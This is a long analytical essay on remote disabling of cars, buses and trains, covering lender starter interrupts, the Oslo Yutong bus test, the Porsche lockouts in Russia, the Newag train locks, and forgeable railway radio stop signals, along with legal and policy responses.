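Both laws also require written disclosure. California already required "buy here, pay here" dealers, who lend to their own customers, to provide written disclosure and 48 hours' warning, according to the California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015). But in 2018 Pew counted only half a dozen states with any rules on the devices. In North Carolina, the ordinary repossession law let a lender disable the car after missed payments.

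Each law has a weakness. Nevada's exempts vehicles for business use, so a bakery that leased a delivery van there would get no protection. It also exempts carmakers and their affiliates when they finance their own cars, even though a carmaker that builds a modem into every car is best placed to disable one remotely. In New Jersey, the clause that makes a violation an unlawful practice refers only to the subsection on who may install a device, while the warning and grace periods are in the next subsection. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it could make the warning and grace periods harder to enforce.

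The lenders' main argument is that the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise turn away. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, which cost it 5% to fund, and a quarter of the borrowers pay nothing back. If it recovers $400 from each of those borrowers by selling the car, it must charge 27% interest to break even. If the device raises the recovery to $600, the break-even rate falls to 20%. Where the law caps interest at 25%, the lender would accept this group only with the device.

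So the argument is sound in principle, but the lawyers who make it to Pew give no figures for how much credit the devices add. A lender with little competition could also keep the savings. Even then, borrowers get some benefit, because the lender can restore a blocked car within minutes of a payment, while a towed one has to come back from an impound lot. Borrowers also avoid a confrontation with a repossession agent in the driveway.

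But cheap enforcement also changes how lenders behave. Crootof points out that lenders used to wait for two or more missed payments, and often called the borrower first to negotiate, because repossession was expensive. Blocking a car remotely costs almost nothing, so lenders have much less reason to call. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, told Pew that many clients' payments fell due at the end of their pay period, when they had little money left. Their cars "were off most of the time", and they could not get to work.

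Lenders make mistakes too, as the CFPB examiners found. Crootof cites a man who said his car shut down routinely even when he was up to date on his $362 monthly payments. He could have shown a repossession agent proof of payment, but a remote shutoff involves no agent, so he used a screwdriver to rig the starter and get home.

The industry objected most to Nevada's rule that a block counts as repossession. Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage* describes the argument that the lender must report a block to a credit bureau despite not taking physical possession of the car. The argument has some merit, since a repossession can damage a credit record for years, while a block may last an afternoon. A less damaging entry for short blocks would address the objection. The warning and the emergency starts seem much harder to oppose, because they place little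 burden on the lender and keep most of the pressure on the borrower to pay.

### Insiders and intruders

The dismissed worker in Austin, Texas, allegedly needed only a colleague's login to disable more than 100 cars. Wired reported at the time that he first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the device and began working through it alphabetically. The trouble ended after five days, when the dealership changed every employee's password. Police used the system's access logs to trace the logins to his home internet connection.

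The system apparently let anyone with a working password disable any number of cars. A dealership rarely has a reason to disable twenty cars in a day. If the system had capped each account at five cars a day, the intruder could have disabled about 25 in those five days, and the first refused order might have alerted someone. Requiring a second person's approval would also have helped.

In 2019 a hacker told the news site Motherboard that they had broken into about 27,000 accounts at two vehicle-tracking services that still had a simple default password. The services could also stop the engines of some vehicles at low speed, but the hacker claimed never to have done this.

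Later, security researchers found flaws in carmakers' web services, including Kia's in 2024 and Subaru's in 2025. An attacker could have unlocked or started a stranger's car knowing little more than its number plate. A flaw like this in a carmaker's server can expose millions of cars. The researchers told the companies, which fixed the flaws before the findings became public.

### The Oslo bus tests

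A manufacturer can access its vehicles' systems without breaking in. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses in isolation inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. According to Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, the site was a disused mine west of Oslo.

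Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong used this connection for software updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Changing its software required a physical connection, according to ScandAsia.

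The test also showed that the bus's cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. Experts found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider fixed them.

In its published findings, Ruter described a capability but did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, or that the testers had stopped one through this connection. Some accounts made stronger claims. Fortune (2025) opened by reporting that the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", but later quoted Ruter's qualifier "in theory". RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, wrote that Ruter had concluded the buses were a national security risk.

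Yutong denied the allegations and called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. It also said that it stores European data in Frankfurt, which matters for privacy but doesn't affect who can send a command to a bus.

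Ruter's account is more convincing on access, because Ruter examined the bus itself. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Yutong may have built no stop command, and its staff may always ask for the operator's approval before updating. But someone who can replace the software that manages a bus's power can add a stop command later. The approval rule protects the operator only if the bus itself enforces it, since Yutong could change a rule that exists only on its own server.

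The same reasoning applies to any manufacturer that updates vehicles over the air, wherever it is based. Manufacturers differ in how likely their government is to demand access and in whether they could refuse. Norway has no security cooperation with China, and the buses matter in both peacetime and wartime. Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, makes this point in Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

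Ruter found that the Yutong bus had only one route between the outside world and its critical functions, which makes the bus easy to disconnect from outside networks. Ruter is also delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Inspection works best against crude changes, because a few harmful lines in a large update are hard to find. The delay also holds up genuine security fixes. Ruter warned that later buses will be harder to secure because they will have more driver assistance and tighter links between systems.

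Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that removing the SIM card is not enough. Tjomsland is part of the test project. One reason to agree is that harmful code could already be in the bus, set to run on a certain date, or could be installed through a mechanic's cable. Removing the card also disables remote diagnostics, which operators use to keep buses running.

Responses so far have focused on purchasing. In August 2026 the Norwegian government proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule for buses where security requires it, with comments due by 19 November 2026. Ruter wants to buy more European buses. *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026) reports that the company has postponed its zero-emission target by three years because of bad roads, which may give it time to find European buses. Ruter also suggested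 that anyone worried about naivety should look at the country's private cars. Hemmer-Hansen reports that Movia, Denmark's largest transport company, plans to tighten its security after the Norwegian test.

Choosing a European supplier reduces the risk from a hostile government, but an intruder could still abuse the supplier's update channel. Operators will need local control over updates whichever bus they buy.

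### Porsches that locked themselves

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) describes sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery. The fault was in the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-installed alarm module with a satellite link. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said cars had lost their connection to the module and that any model could lock itself.

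The module checks for towing, tampering and attempts to jam its signal. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the cars reacted to the lost satellite channel as if someone were trying to steal them. This design keeps thieves from defeating the alarm by jamming it, but a module that treats a lost signal as theft will also lock out the owner when the satellite service fails. Intoxalock's interlocks similarly treated an outage as evasion, though they did not shut off engines that were already running.

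A Rolf representative said someone might have done this deliberately, but no evidence of that has emerged. The suspicion was easy to believe because Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche told a German magazine that the Russian cars had a country-specific version that its parent company, Porsche AG, was not responsible for, and that other markets were unaffected.

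This evidence does not establish whether the shutdown was deliberate. Cars in other markets would have kept working after a deliberate cut-off aimed at Russia, but also after a fault in a system used only there. Some owners got their cars going by rebooting the module or disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours, which suggests that the lock was in the car's own electronics but does not show what triggered it. A log of the module's last messages might have revealed whether it received an order to shut down or lost its signal, but owners had no such log.

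Whatever the cause, the module could have done less harm by sounding an alarm when it lost its signal and letting anyone with the right key drive on. Thieves with stolen keys would then get away more often, but no engine would cut out on the road because of a lost satellite signal.

### Former partners

A carmaker's app usually gives control to whoever set up the account, and after a separation that person may not be the one who drives the car. One woman says her former husband opened her BMW through an app. The password was his, so stricter password requirements would not have helped her.

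California and New York require carmakers, and companies that run connected services for them, to end another person's remote access promptly when a qualifying person asks, according to the law firm BFKN. New York's law took effect on 15 May 2025 and California's, which aims to protect survivors of domestic abuse, on 1 July 2025. Neither law expressly mentions dealers, although a dealership is an obvious place to ask for help. BFKN sees some risk that the laws cover dealers anyway.

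Carmakers need to verify requests to remove another user, because if a phone call were enough, an abusive partner could use the procedure to take over the survivor's account. But each document the company demands gives the abuser more time to track or unlock the car. A control inside the car that suspends all remote access until the company has resolved the dispute would partly solve this problem. The driver could use it immediately, and it would not give anyone control of the account. It would have to leave emergency calls working, and it should require the key and a code to guard against thieves.

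### Who should pay for the harm

Someone stranded when a company remotely disables a car may have trouble getting compensation. Crootof argues that the law currently protects these companies, whose contracts disclaim liability. Warranty law treats goods and services differently, and a connected car is both. If the contract mentioned that the company might disable the car, the owner counts as having been warned, which undermines several other claims. And if a stranded driver is assaulted, a court may blame only the attacker.

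Crootof proposes that companies have a duty to interfere remotely only when it is reasonably safe, and that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that waive liability for foreseeable physical harm. The duty would be stricter when a company acts for its own benefit than when it complies with a regulation or protects the public. Courts could treat dangerous interference as a new kind of product defect. For devices on which people's lives depend, they could hold companies to the higher standard of loyalty that applies to doctors and lawyers. Companies would also be liable more often when a remote command they send exposes someone to harm by a third person.

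The economic case for this is that liability makes the sender count the other person's losses. In the earlier example of a lender with unreliable records, counting the borrower's $150 in lost wages raised the threshold for blocking the car from 2.4% to 44%. Crootof's duty would not by itself raise the threshold that far, because it covers physical harm and property damage rather than wages. Few borrowers sue, and if only one wrongly blocked borrower in ten recovered the $150, the threshold would be about 9%.

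Crootof acknowledges that contracts often force customers into private arbitration and that lawsuits cost more than most of these losses. Companies could also write new terms to replace any warranty that courts imply. Liability might discourage useful innovation, though Crootof thinks "a light chill may be warranted" where safety is at stake.

The surveillance objection is more serious. A company that must disable cars safely has a reason to learn where the car is and who is in it. Crootof's own example of a good state rule would let a starter interrupt disable a car only when it is parked within five miles of where it spends 60% of its time. Applying that rule requires a history of the car's movements. The device could store this history locally and send the lender only a yes or no, but the law would have to mandate this, because location data is worth money to lenders.

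Lenders faced with liability might also go back to repossessing cars with tow trucks, which leads to arguments and occasional violence, or stop lending to the riskiest borrowers. This risk favours clear rules over open-ended lawsuits. A lender can follow a rule that requires 48 hours' warning and an emergency start, and price it into the loan, but it can only guess what a jury will call reasonable.

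Lawsuits remain useful where no legislature has foreseen the problem. Crootof's proposal counts ending a service as remote interference, so it could cover a company whose cars lock when the company switches off a server. One version of the proposed new product defect would also cover harm that criminal hackers cause. Under that version, a tracking company that gave all its customers the same default password could have to pay if a hacker stopped an engine and caused a crash.

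## The Polish trains that stopped after visits to rival workshops

The Porsche owners in Russia could not find out whether their cars had received an order to shut down or had lost a signal. When trains at a Polish railway workshop would not start, the workshop hired people to read the trains' software.

### From the tender to the hackers

In 2016 Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, bought eleven Impuls electric trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. After a million kilometres, each train needs a major overhaul, in which a workshop takes it apart, sends components to their makers for checks and reassembles it. The railway invited bids for this work in June 2021. An independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with a bid of about $5.5 million. Newag bid about $750,000 more, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023).

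SPS followed the manufacturer's manual of some 20,000 pages. In spring 2022 it finished overhauling the first train, but the train would not move. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, by Redford, q3k and MrTick, describes what a driver sees in a train like this. The screens show that it is ready, and the brakes release when the driver pushes the lever forward, but nothing else happens. The inverters were supplying no voltage to the motors. A second train had the same problem after its overhaul. When SPS coupled a working train to one of the disabled ones to tow it, the working train stopped too. BadCyber does not explain why. A workshop in Szczecin had similar trouble with another Impuls.

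With six of its longest trains out of service, the railway ran shorter, overcrowded ones. SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million), according to Rollingstock.

Accounts differ on whether Newag tried to help. BadCyber reports that it refused. According to the chronology in Newag's 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?"), the company requested missing records and then asked SPS to send the train to Newag's plant in Nowy Sącz. SPS replied that it could not move the train because it had asked for a court expert to examine it.

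SPS then searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for its success in hacking competitions. Michał Kowalczyk (Redford), Sergiusz Bazański (q3k) and Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick) took the job. They started the first train in August 2022, less than an hour before a delegation from the railway arrived. The railway had been about to cancel the contract and give the work to Newag, but let SPS carry on. The researchers published their findings at a conference in Warsaw on 5 December 2023.

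### What the researchers found

They began by comparing memory copied from the on-board computers of trains that ran and trains that did not. Almost every train had its own software version and set of functions, so most of the differences were irrelevant. Eventually they found a few stored values that were set in one train and zero in another.

This difference could have resulted from the breakdown rather than caused it, so the researchers tested it. An on-board computer will run on a desk for a short while before it detects that the rest of the train is missing, long enough to show whether it would switch on the inverters. The researchers changed the values until they found a combination that worked on the desk. After one more correction, it also worked in a train in which the mechanics had found no fault.

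This showed which values held the train back, but not why the software had set them. To find that out, the researchers spent months decompiling the program, which means turning machine code back into something a person can read. They report several kinds of lock:

| Condition in the software | Effect |
|---|---|
| The train spends at least ten days inside one of several workshop areas | It will not run |
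| Someone replaces a component, which the software detects from the serial number | It will not run |
| The train has covered a million kilometres | It "breaks down" |
| The date falls in certain parts of November or December | It reports a failed compressor and does not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current |

The software defined each workshop area by a range of latitudes and longitudes. One area measures about 40 by 550 metres, calculated from the figures BadCyber published. It lies beside the main station in Bydgoszcz, on the site of Pesa, a rival manufacturer, so someone must have chosen it deliberately. Another area covered Newag's own plant but had an extra condition, which BadCyber presumes was for testing.

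Ten days is a sensible threshold for detecting an overhaul, because SPS had 60 working days for each train and a train in daily use seldom stands still for long. A train waiting for spare parts in its owner's depot may also stand for ten days, but the location test would exclude it. Whoever wrote the condition seems to have taken care to avoid false activations.

Whoever wrote the date lock was less careful. The program checked separately whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021, so the lock was on only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December each year from 2021. The train was due for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and returned to traffic in January 2022, when the lock was off. It stopped on 21 November 2022, when it was not in a workshop. Mechanics checked the compressor and found nothing wrong.

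The researchers also found a hidden way to release one of the locks from the driver's cab. A software update removed this release method after the press reported that SPS had got a train running. If this account is right, whoever prepared the update knew that the lock existed.

On one train, the computer sent the status of the lock to a device linked to a mobile modem, so someone elsewhere could have learned that the train had locked. BadCyber does not report that anyone sent a lock command to the train through the modem, so the locks appear to have been on-board overrides.

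The team examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. The researchers said they were "100% certain" of their findings, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*.

### Newag's defence

Newag denies ever building in anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. Its spokesman told a Polish journalist in April 2024 that the source code contained no such function (Woźniak, *Newag admits*).

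The company also argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that sells new trains. This argument has some force, but the overhaul of these eleven trains alone was worth more than $6 million at Newag's price, and a lock does little harm to the manufacturer's reputation if people blame the breakdown on a competitor's incompetence.

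In 2022 Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but BadCyber says no such system appears in the 20,000 pages of documentation. In its white paper, Newag now blames people who could not start the trains because they lacked the skills and the licence. It says Koleje Dolnośląskie never bought the control software or a licence to use it, and SPS never asked for one. It also says that European railway law, unlike the rules for cars, gives operators no general right to have outside companies do repairs. Dragon Sector told Gizmodo that they had never heard of these licences. Even if Newag is right about them, a missing licence explains why a workshop has no diagnostic software, but not why a train in working order reports a broken compressor in the last week of November.

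Newag also offers tampering as an explanation. In May 2022, after reading data from one train's event recorder, it accused SPS of interfering with the software, which SPS denied. It reported suspected tampering with a recorder to prosecutors that June and went to the civilian and military security services in April 2023. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have altered the control software. It wants any train with signs of interference taken out of service until the software licence holder, in practice Newag, has checked it.

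Dragon Sector is unlikely to have caused the stoppages, since SPS hired the team because the trains had already stopped. The overhauls are also hard to blame because, according to Newag's chronology, the railway reported faults in June 2022 in two trains that had not yet gone in for overhaul.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), mainly over copyright. Newag says in the suit that the researchers installed no modified software, despite its earlier hints about tampering. Woźniak attributes this to the Top System ruling, in which the European Union's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, and that switching off a harmful function counts as a correction. Newag therefore argues that the researchers corrected nothing and only changed a stored value, so they had no need to decompile the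 program.

The problem with this argument is that nobody could have known which value to change without reading the program. Newag may have a stronger argument that SPS and its client were not lawful purchasers, although a railway that buys a train presumably also buys the right to use the software needed to run it.

The researchers changed only stored settings. Changing the program itself would have required recertifying it before the train could carry passengers, so they left the train's date lock as it was, Woźniak reports.

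Newag also cites a copyright warning on the trains' screens as proof that the hackers knew they were breaking the law. Woźniak infers that the warning appeared when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, which was also one of the conditions for a lock. The screens run on a separate system from the one that held the locks, so both systems apparently contained the same test. When asked what triggered the warning, Newag's spokesman said the company did not know because it was not the author.

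### Officials, operators and courts

SPS reported the matter to CSIRT NASK, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, in December 2022. Olszewski (2024), a secretary of state at the digital affairs ministry, told parliament that the team found Dragon Sector's reports credible, factual and consistent with accepted practice in digital forensics. The team thought a crime might have taken place, and briefed the anti-corruption bureau and the internal security agency within weeks. In May 2023 a researcher presented the reports to the government's cybersecurity council at a meeting that Olszewski (2025) describes as classified, and the public did not learn of the matter until that December.

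According to Newag, the competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a contractual dispute. In questions that Olszewski answered in 2024, a member of parliament cited press reports that the rail regulator could withdraw trains only for breaches of the railway act and had found none. The infrastructure ministry refused to comment while prosecutors were working on the case (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

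Railways were more forthcoming at three sessions of a parliamentary group. Redford, q3k and MrTick report in *We've not been trained for this* that operators said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took the company ten minutes. Newag told Woźniak that it had been "restoring integrity" to the systems. An executive of Koleje Mazowieckie, which serves the Warsaw region, said that it ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains.

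| Proceeding | Subject | Last known state |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation, Kraków | Whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss | Open in May 2025 |
| Anti-corruption bureau's audit, Szczecin | Whether technical features of 17 Newag trains restricted competition for servicing them | Began in March 2024 |
| Newag's suit, Warsaw | Copyright and related claims against SPS and the researchers | First hearing in August 2024; legal proceedings continuing in May 2025 |
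| Newag's complaint about a train's recorder | Alleged tampering with the distance reading | Passed to prosecutors in Inowrocław in 2022 |

Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor, listed fraud, computer fraud and sabotage of important data among the offences under investigation in Kraków. Myrcha (2025), a secretary of state at the justice ministry, said the evidence so far did not support a further charge of endangering the public. The audit concerns a 2016 contract with the region of West Pomerania, according to the CBA's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. As of late 2026, no charges, audit findings or judgment appear to have become public.

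Nobody disputes that the trains stopped, and Newag accepts in its own suit that changing a stored value unlocked them. The claim that the trains had deliberate locks rests on Dragon Sector's analysis. CSIRT NASK found that analysis credible, but Olszewski does not mention the CSIRT team itself extracting the software from a train. Newag rejects the analysis but has offered no convincing explanation for the dates and coordinates.

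Nobody has established who wrote the locks. Myrcha calls finding those people one of the investigation's most important aims, and prosecutors plan to commission an expert opinion on how the trains were built and how the software was put into use. The evidence points towards the manufacturer, which supplied the trains, competed with the workshops on the list and could get locked trains moving again. But a supplier or a few employees could have added the code without management's knowledge, and that would matter a great deal in a criminal court.

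### A genuine command that the owner never agreed to

Koleje Dolnośląskie's problem was that it had not agreed to the locks and did not know about them. Checking the software's digital signature, which proves that a program is authentic, would not have helped, because if the locks came from the manufacturer, they would have passed the check.

Disclosing the lock would have changed the tender. A railway that knew its trains would lock after ten days in a competitor's workshop could have demanded the lock's removal, bought other trains, or at least recognised that SPS's lower price was worth nothing. Drone pilots can accept a map boundary that grounds their aircraft partly because they can look it up.

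The false fault message did further harm because SPS's mechanics spent months looking for a defect while the penalties mounted. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, but MCAS did not report a false fault to explain its actions. A borrower whose car beeps over a missed payment at least knows whom to call. An owner who believes that a machine is broken has no reason to challenge the decision to disable it, and may pay the party that disabled it for the repair.

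Security measures can make such a lock harder to find. The researchers accessed the program through a debugging interface. Newag has since recommended that operators seal the service connectors and control access to the computers. These measures are a reasonable defense against saboteurs, but they would also keep out anyone the owner hires to look for hidden functions, unless the owner controls the access.

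Woźniak proposes that public bodies buy trains only with full documentation, the source code and a licence that lets outside contractors modify it. Manufacturers will resist handing over source code, and some of their reasons are legitimate commercial ones. A more modest demand would be a complete list of the conditions under which the software will stop a train that has no fault, with independent access to the software and its logs to check the list. An honest manufacturer could supply the list at very little cost. Public buyers still have chances to ask for it, since the Małopolska region ordered seven more trains from Newag in January 2026, according to Railway Gazette's *Newag news*.

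## Emergency stop signals sent to trains by radio

Stopping a train from outside can be much easier than unlocking the Newag trains, which took researchers months of reading software. Railways use radio signals that order trains to brake, and some of these signals carry no proof of who sent them.

A radio stop overrides the driver remotely, and the long braking distances of trains strongly justify it. A train braking at 1 m/s² needs about a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h and about 3.5 km from 300 km/h. At those speeds, a driver who sees an obstacle on the track usually sees it too late to stop, so the warning has to come from someone else.

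Three systems show different ways of sending such an order:

| | Poland's radio-stop | North American end-of-train link | Taiwan's general alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended sender | Railway staff | The train's own locomotive | Railway staff |
| What it reaches | Trains within radio range | One train | Trains near the sender |
| What applies the brakes | Equipment on the train | A device on the last wagon | The driver |
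| Protection against forgery | None | None, only a checksum against errors | Settings reportedly unchanged for 19 years |

### Poland's radio-stop

The Polish signal activates the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast it without permission in West Pomerania, in north-western Poland, and delayed more than 20 train services, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Other false signals followed around the country that weekend. In some places, railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios.

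On the Sunday morning, three false signals stopped several trains in Podlaskie, in the north-east. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in a flat in Białystok early that afternoon. One was a police officer, and the force suspended him and began to dismiss him. Both men faced up to eight years in prison on charges that included causing an imminent danger to land traffic. This was capture rather than abuse, since neither man is reported to have had any authority over trains. The officer would not have needed police access, because the signal works for anyone who can transmit it.

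The Polish cybersecurity site Niebezpiecznik objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had broken into anything and the description of the signal was public. The site called the incidents pranks and predicted more of them. A deputy interior minister, Paweł Szefernaker, saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. These views are compatible, because the signal was easy to send whatever the sender's motive. The network's operator, PKP PLK, said the West Pomeranian incident had disrupted timetables but had not endangered passengers.

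Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined how the railways handle crises partly because of false radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. The auditors found that the minister responsible for rail had left railway emergencies out of the ministry's crisis plan, although the plan covered similar events on roads. They judged the railway companies' own procedures more favorably.

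Poland has been building a digital railway radio network that can check which radios may use it, but as of late 2026 the operator does not appear to have announced that the old stop signal is no longer in use.

### The North American end-of-train link

A freight train's air brakes work through a pipe that runs the length of the train. When the driver lowers the pressure in the pipe, the brakes come on, starting at the front. If something blocks the pipe, the drop in pressure may not reach the wagons behind the blockage, and a long train braking only with its front wagons may not stop in time.

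Railways put a device on the last wagon to report by radio to a unit in the locomotive. The device replaced the caboose, a wagon at the back where some of the crew used to ride. With the two-way version, the driver can also signal the device to apply the brakes from the rear. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997) set US rules for the use and design of the two-way version.

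The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a warning about the radio link on 10 July 2025. Its September update, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, warns that an attacker could send brake commands to the rear device, stopping the train suddenly or causing its brakes to fail. The weakness affects every version of the protocol, which several manufacturers use. Each message includes a checksum, but this does not identify the sender.

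### Why a checksum detects accidents but not forgery

Suppose a message consists of the digits 4, 7 and 2. The sender adds them up to get 13 and attaches the last digit of the total, 3, as a checksum. If interference turns the 7 into a 1, the receiver adds up 4, 1 and 2, gets 7 instead of 3, and rejects the message. Real checksums are longer and follow better rules. A 16-bit checksum would let through only about one in 65,000 randomly garbled messages.

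A checksum can catch garbled messages, but it does not stop forged ones, because a forger can calculate it as easily as the sender can. To send 9, 1 and 5, a forger adds them up, gets 15 and attaches the last digit, 5, and the receiver accepts the message. The rule cannot stay secret for long, because every manufacturer has to build it into its equipment. A longer checksum would not help, because the forger could calculate that too.

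Authentication adds a secret to the calculation. Suppose the sender and receiver both know the number 6 and add it to the total, so that 4, 7 and 2 now give 19, and the attached digit is 9. A forger who doesn't know the secret has a one in ten chance of guessing the digit. This is still far too weak, because anyone who overhears the message can subtract 13 from 19 to recover the 6. Real systems combine the message with a long secret key in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, and they also need a safeguard against someone replaying a genuine command.

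Before July 2025, the end-of-train link checked every message for noise, which was the main threat its designers had in mind.

### Twenty years of warnings

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, found the weakness in 2012. He later learned that someone had already reported it in 2005 to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group that maintains the protocol. Smith says the AAR wanted real-world proof, not just a laboratory demonstration. Getting that proof could have meant interfering with a train's brakes.

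In 2016 *Boston Review* published an article based on Smith's findings, and the AAR called it inaccurate. Eric Reuter found the weakness independently and presented it at a hacker conference in 2018. Smith submitted the findings to the government again in 2024, which led to the 2025 warning. Much of this history is Smith's account, and the AAR did not respond to Cybersecurity Dive's request for comment. But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, confirmed that the industry had understood the problem for more than a decade.

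Smith says an attacker could derail trains or shut down the whole national railway, cheaply and from far away, but Butera says an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. The need for deep knowledge is hard to reconcile with CISA's own warning, in which CISA rates the complexity of the attack as low.

Butera argues more convincingly that a large-scale attack would be difficult. Each link joins one locomotive to one rear device, so an attacker has to be within radio range of every train they want to stop, and shutting down the national railway would take a great many transmitters. Although a nationwide attack is unlikely, a single freight train can still cause a disaster in a town beside the line. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness.

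CISA also recommends firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet. These are sound general precautions, but they don't stop a forged radio message, which goes straight to the last wagon. The lasting solution is to replace the protocol and the equipment that uses it.

The AAR chose a new protocol in spring 2025. Ondas (2025), the company that announced the choice and hopes to supply the equipment, estimated that about 70,000 systems would need an upgrade. SecurityWeek reported that these were roughly 25,000 units in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains, and that the work should begin in 2026. But Smith said the new systems would not be ready until 2027 at the earliest. By early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement that the replacement had begun.

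The changeover will probably be slow and awkward. A new rear device that still accepts commands from old locomotives will also accept forged commands in the same format, but one that rejects all old messages cannot protect a train pulled by an old locomotive. Railroads will therefore get the full benefit only when they can switch off the old protocol, which may be years after the first new device enters service.

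### Taiwan's false general alarm

At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, Taiwan High Speed Rail's control centre received a general alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance worker's handheld radio. Trains made emergency stops, and staff inspected the line. When the control centre called back, the sender gave contradictory answers and broke off contact, according to the company's statement in the Taipei Times (2026). The company then confirmed that none of its handheld radios was missing, and went to the police the next day.

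According to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*, radio logs and surveillance cameras led the police to a 23-year-old student named Lin, who had imitated one of the railway's radios. The police found that he could also access radio frequencies of a fire department and an airport metro line.

Early accounts differed on the alarm's effects. The company said it affected three trains, while a later Taipei Times (2026) report on a legislative hearing put the number at four. Some articles reported that the trains had stopped automatically, and The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reported that the entire network was disrupted for 48 minutes.

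The indictment of 7 October 2026 resolves most of this. *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026) reports that the alarm stopped three trains in passenger service and a fourth that was running empty, which probably explains why the company counted three. A computer automatically relayed the alarm to drivers near the sender, who then braked by hand. The 48 minutes are the total delay for all four trains, an average of 12 minutes each. That fits the company's statement that normal service resumed at 11:43 p.m., after 20 minutes.

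The claim about 19 years is less certain. *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack* (Paganini, 2026) cites local reports that the railway had never changed the radio system's parameters in that time, or since the line opened in 2007. The Next Web refers to cryptographic keys instead. The difference matters because a key is meant to be secret, while a parameter may be a setting that every radio on the network shares. In 張's account of the indictment, a 20-year-old friend gave Lin a radio and the full parameters. According to heise online, it was unclear whether the railway's signals were encrypted, or whether Lin had used flaws in the radio standard that researchers published in 2023.

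A legislator said that Lin had got past seven layers of verification. Seven layers add little security if they all depend on values that one person can give to another and that stay valid for two decades.

Lin's lawyer said the radio had been in his pocket and he had pressed the button by accident. An accidental press would not explain how the radio was set up as one of the railway's. Prosecutors attribute the act to curiosity about radio technology and have asked for two years in prison. They also charged the friend with helping him.

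The government's Railway Bureau inspected the company and told it to monitor the radio network, renew the identity codes and manage the equipment better. By September the company had done all three, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*. It had also added encrypted identity checks and a way to detect radios that register from an unexpected place. The added identity checks suggest that the earlier ones were inadequate. An unexpected location should probably alert the control centre without blocking the radio, since staff may be working somewhere unusual in an emergency.

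Nobody had notified the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board. A deputy minister explained that incidents must meet certain criteria to be reported to the board, and promised to discuss adding this kind of incident. The board seems the right body to assess whether the next false alarm could hurt someone.

### Should anyone be able to stop a train?

A serious argument for accepting emergency stop signals without authentication is that a track worker who sees a landslide has seconds to act and may grab whichever radio is nearest. If trains reject the alarm because that radio's key has expired, people may die, whereas a false alarm usually only delays trains.

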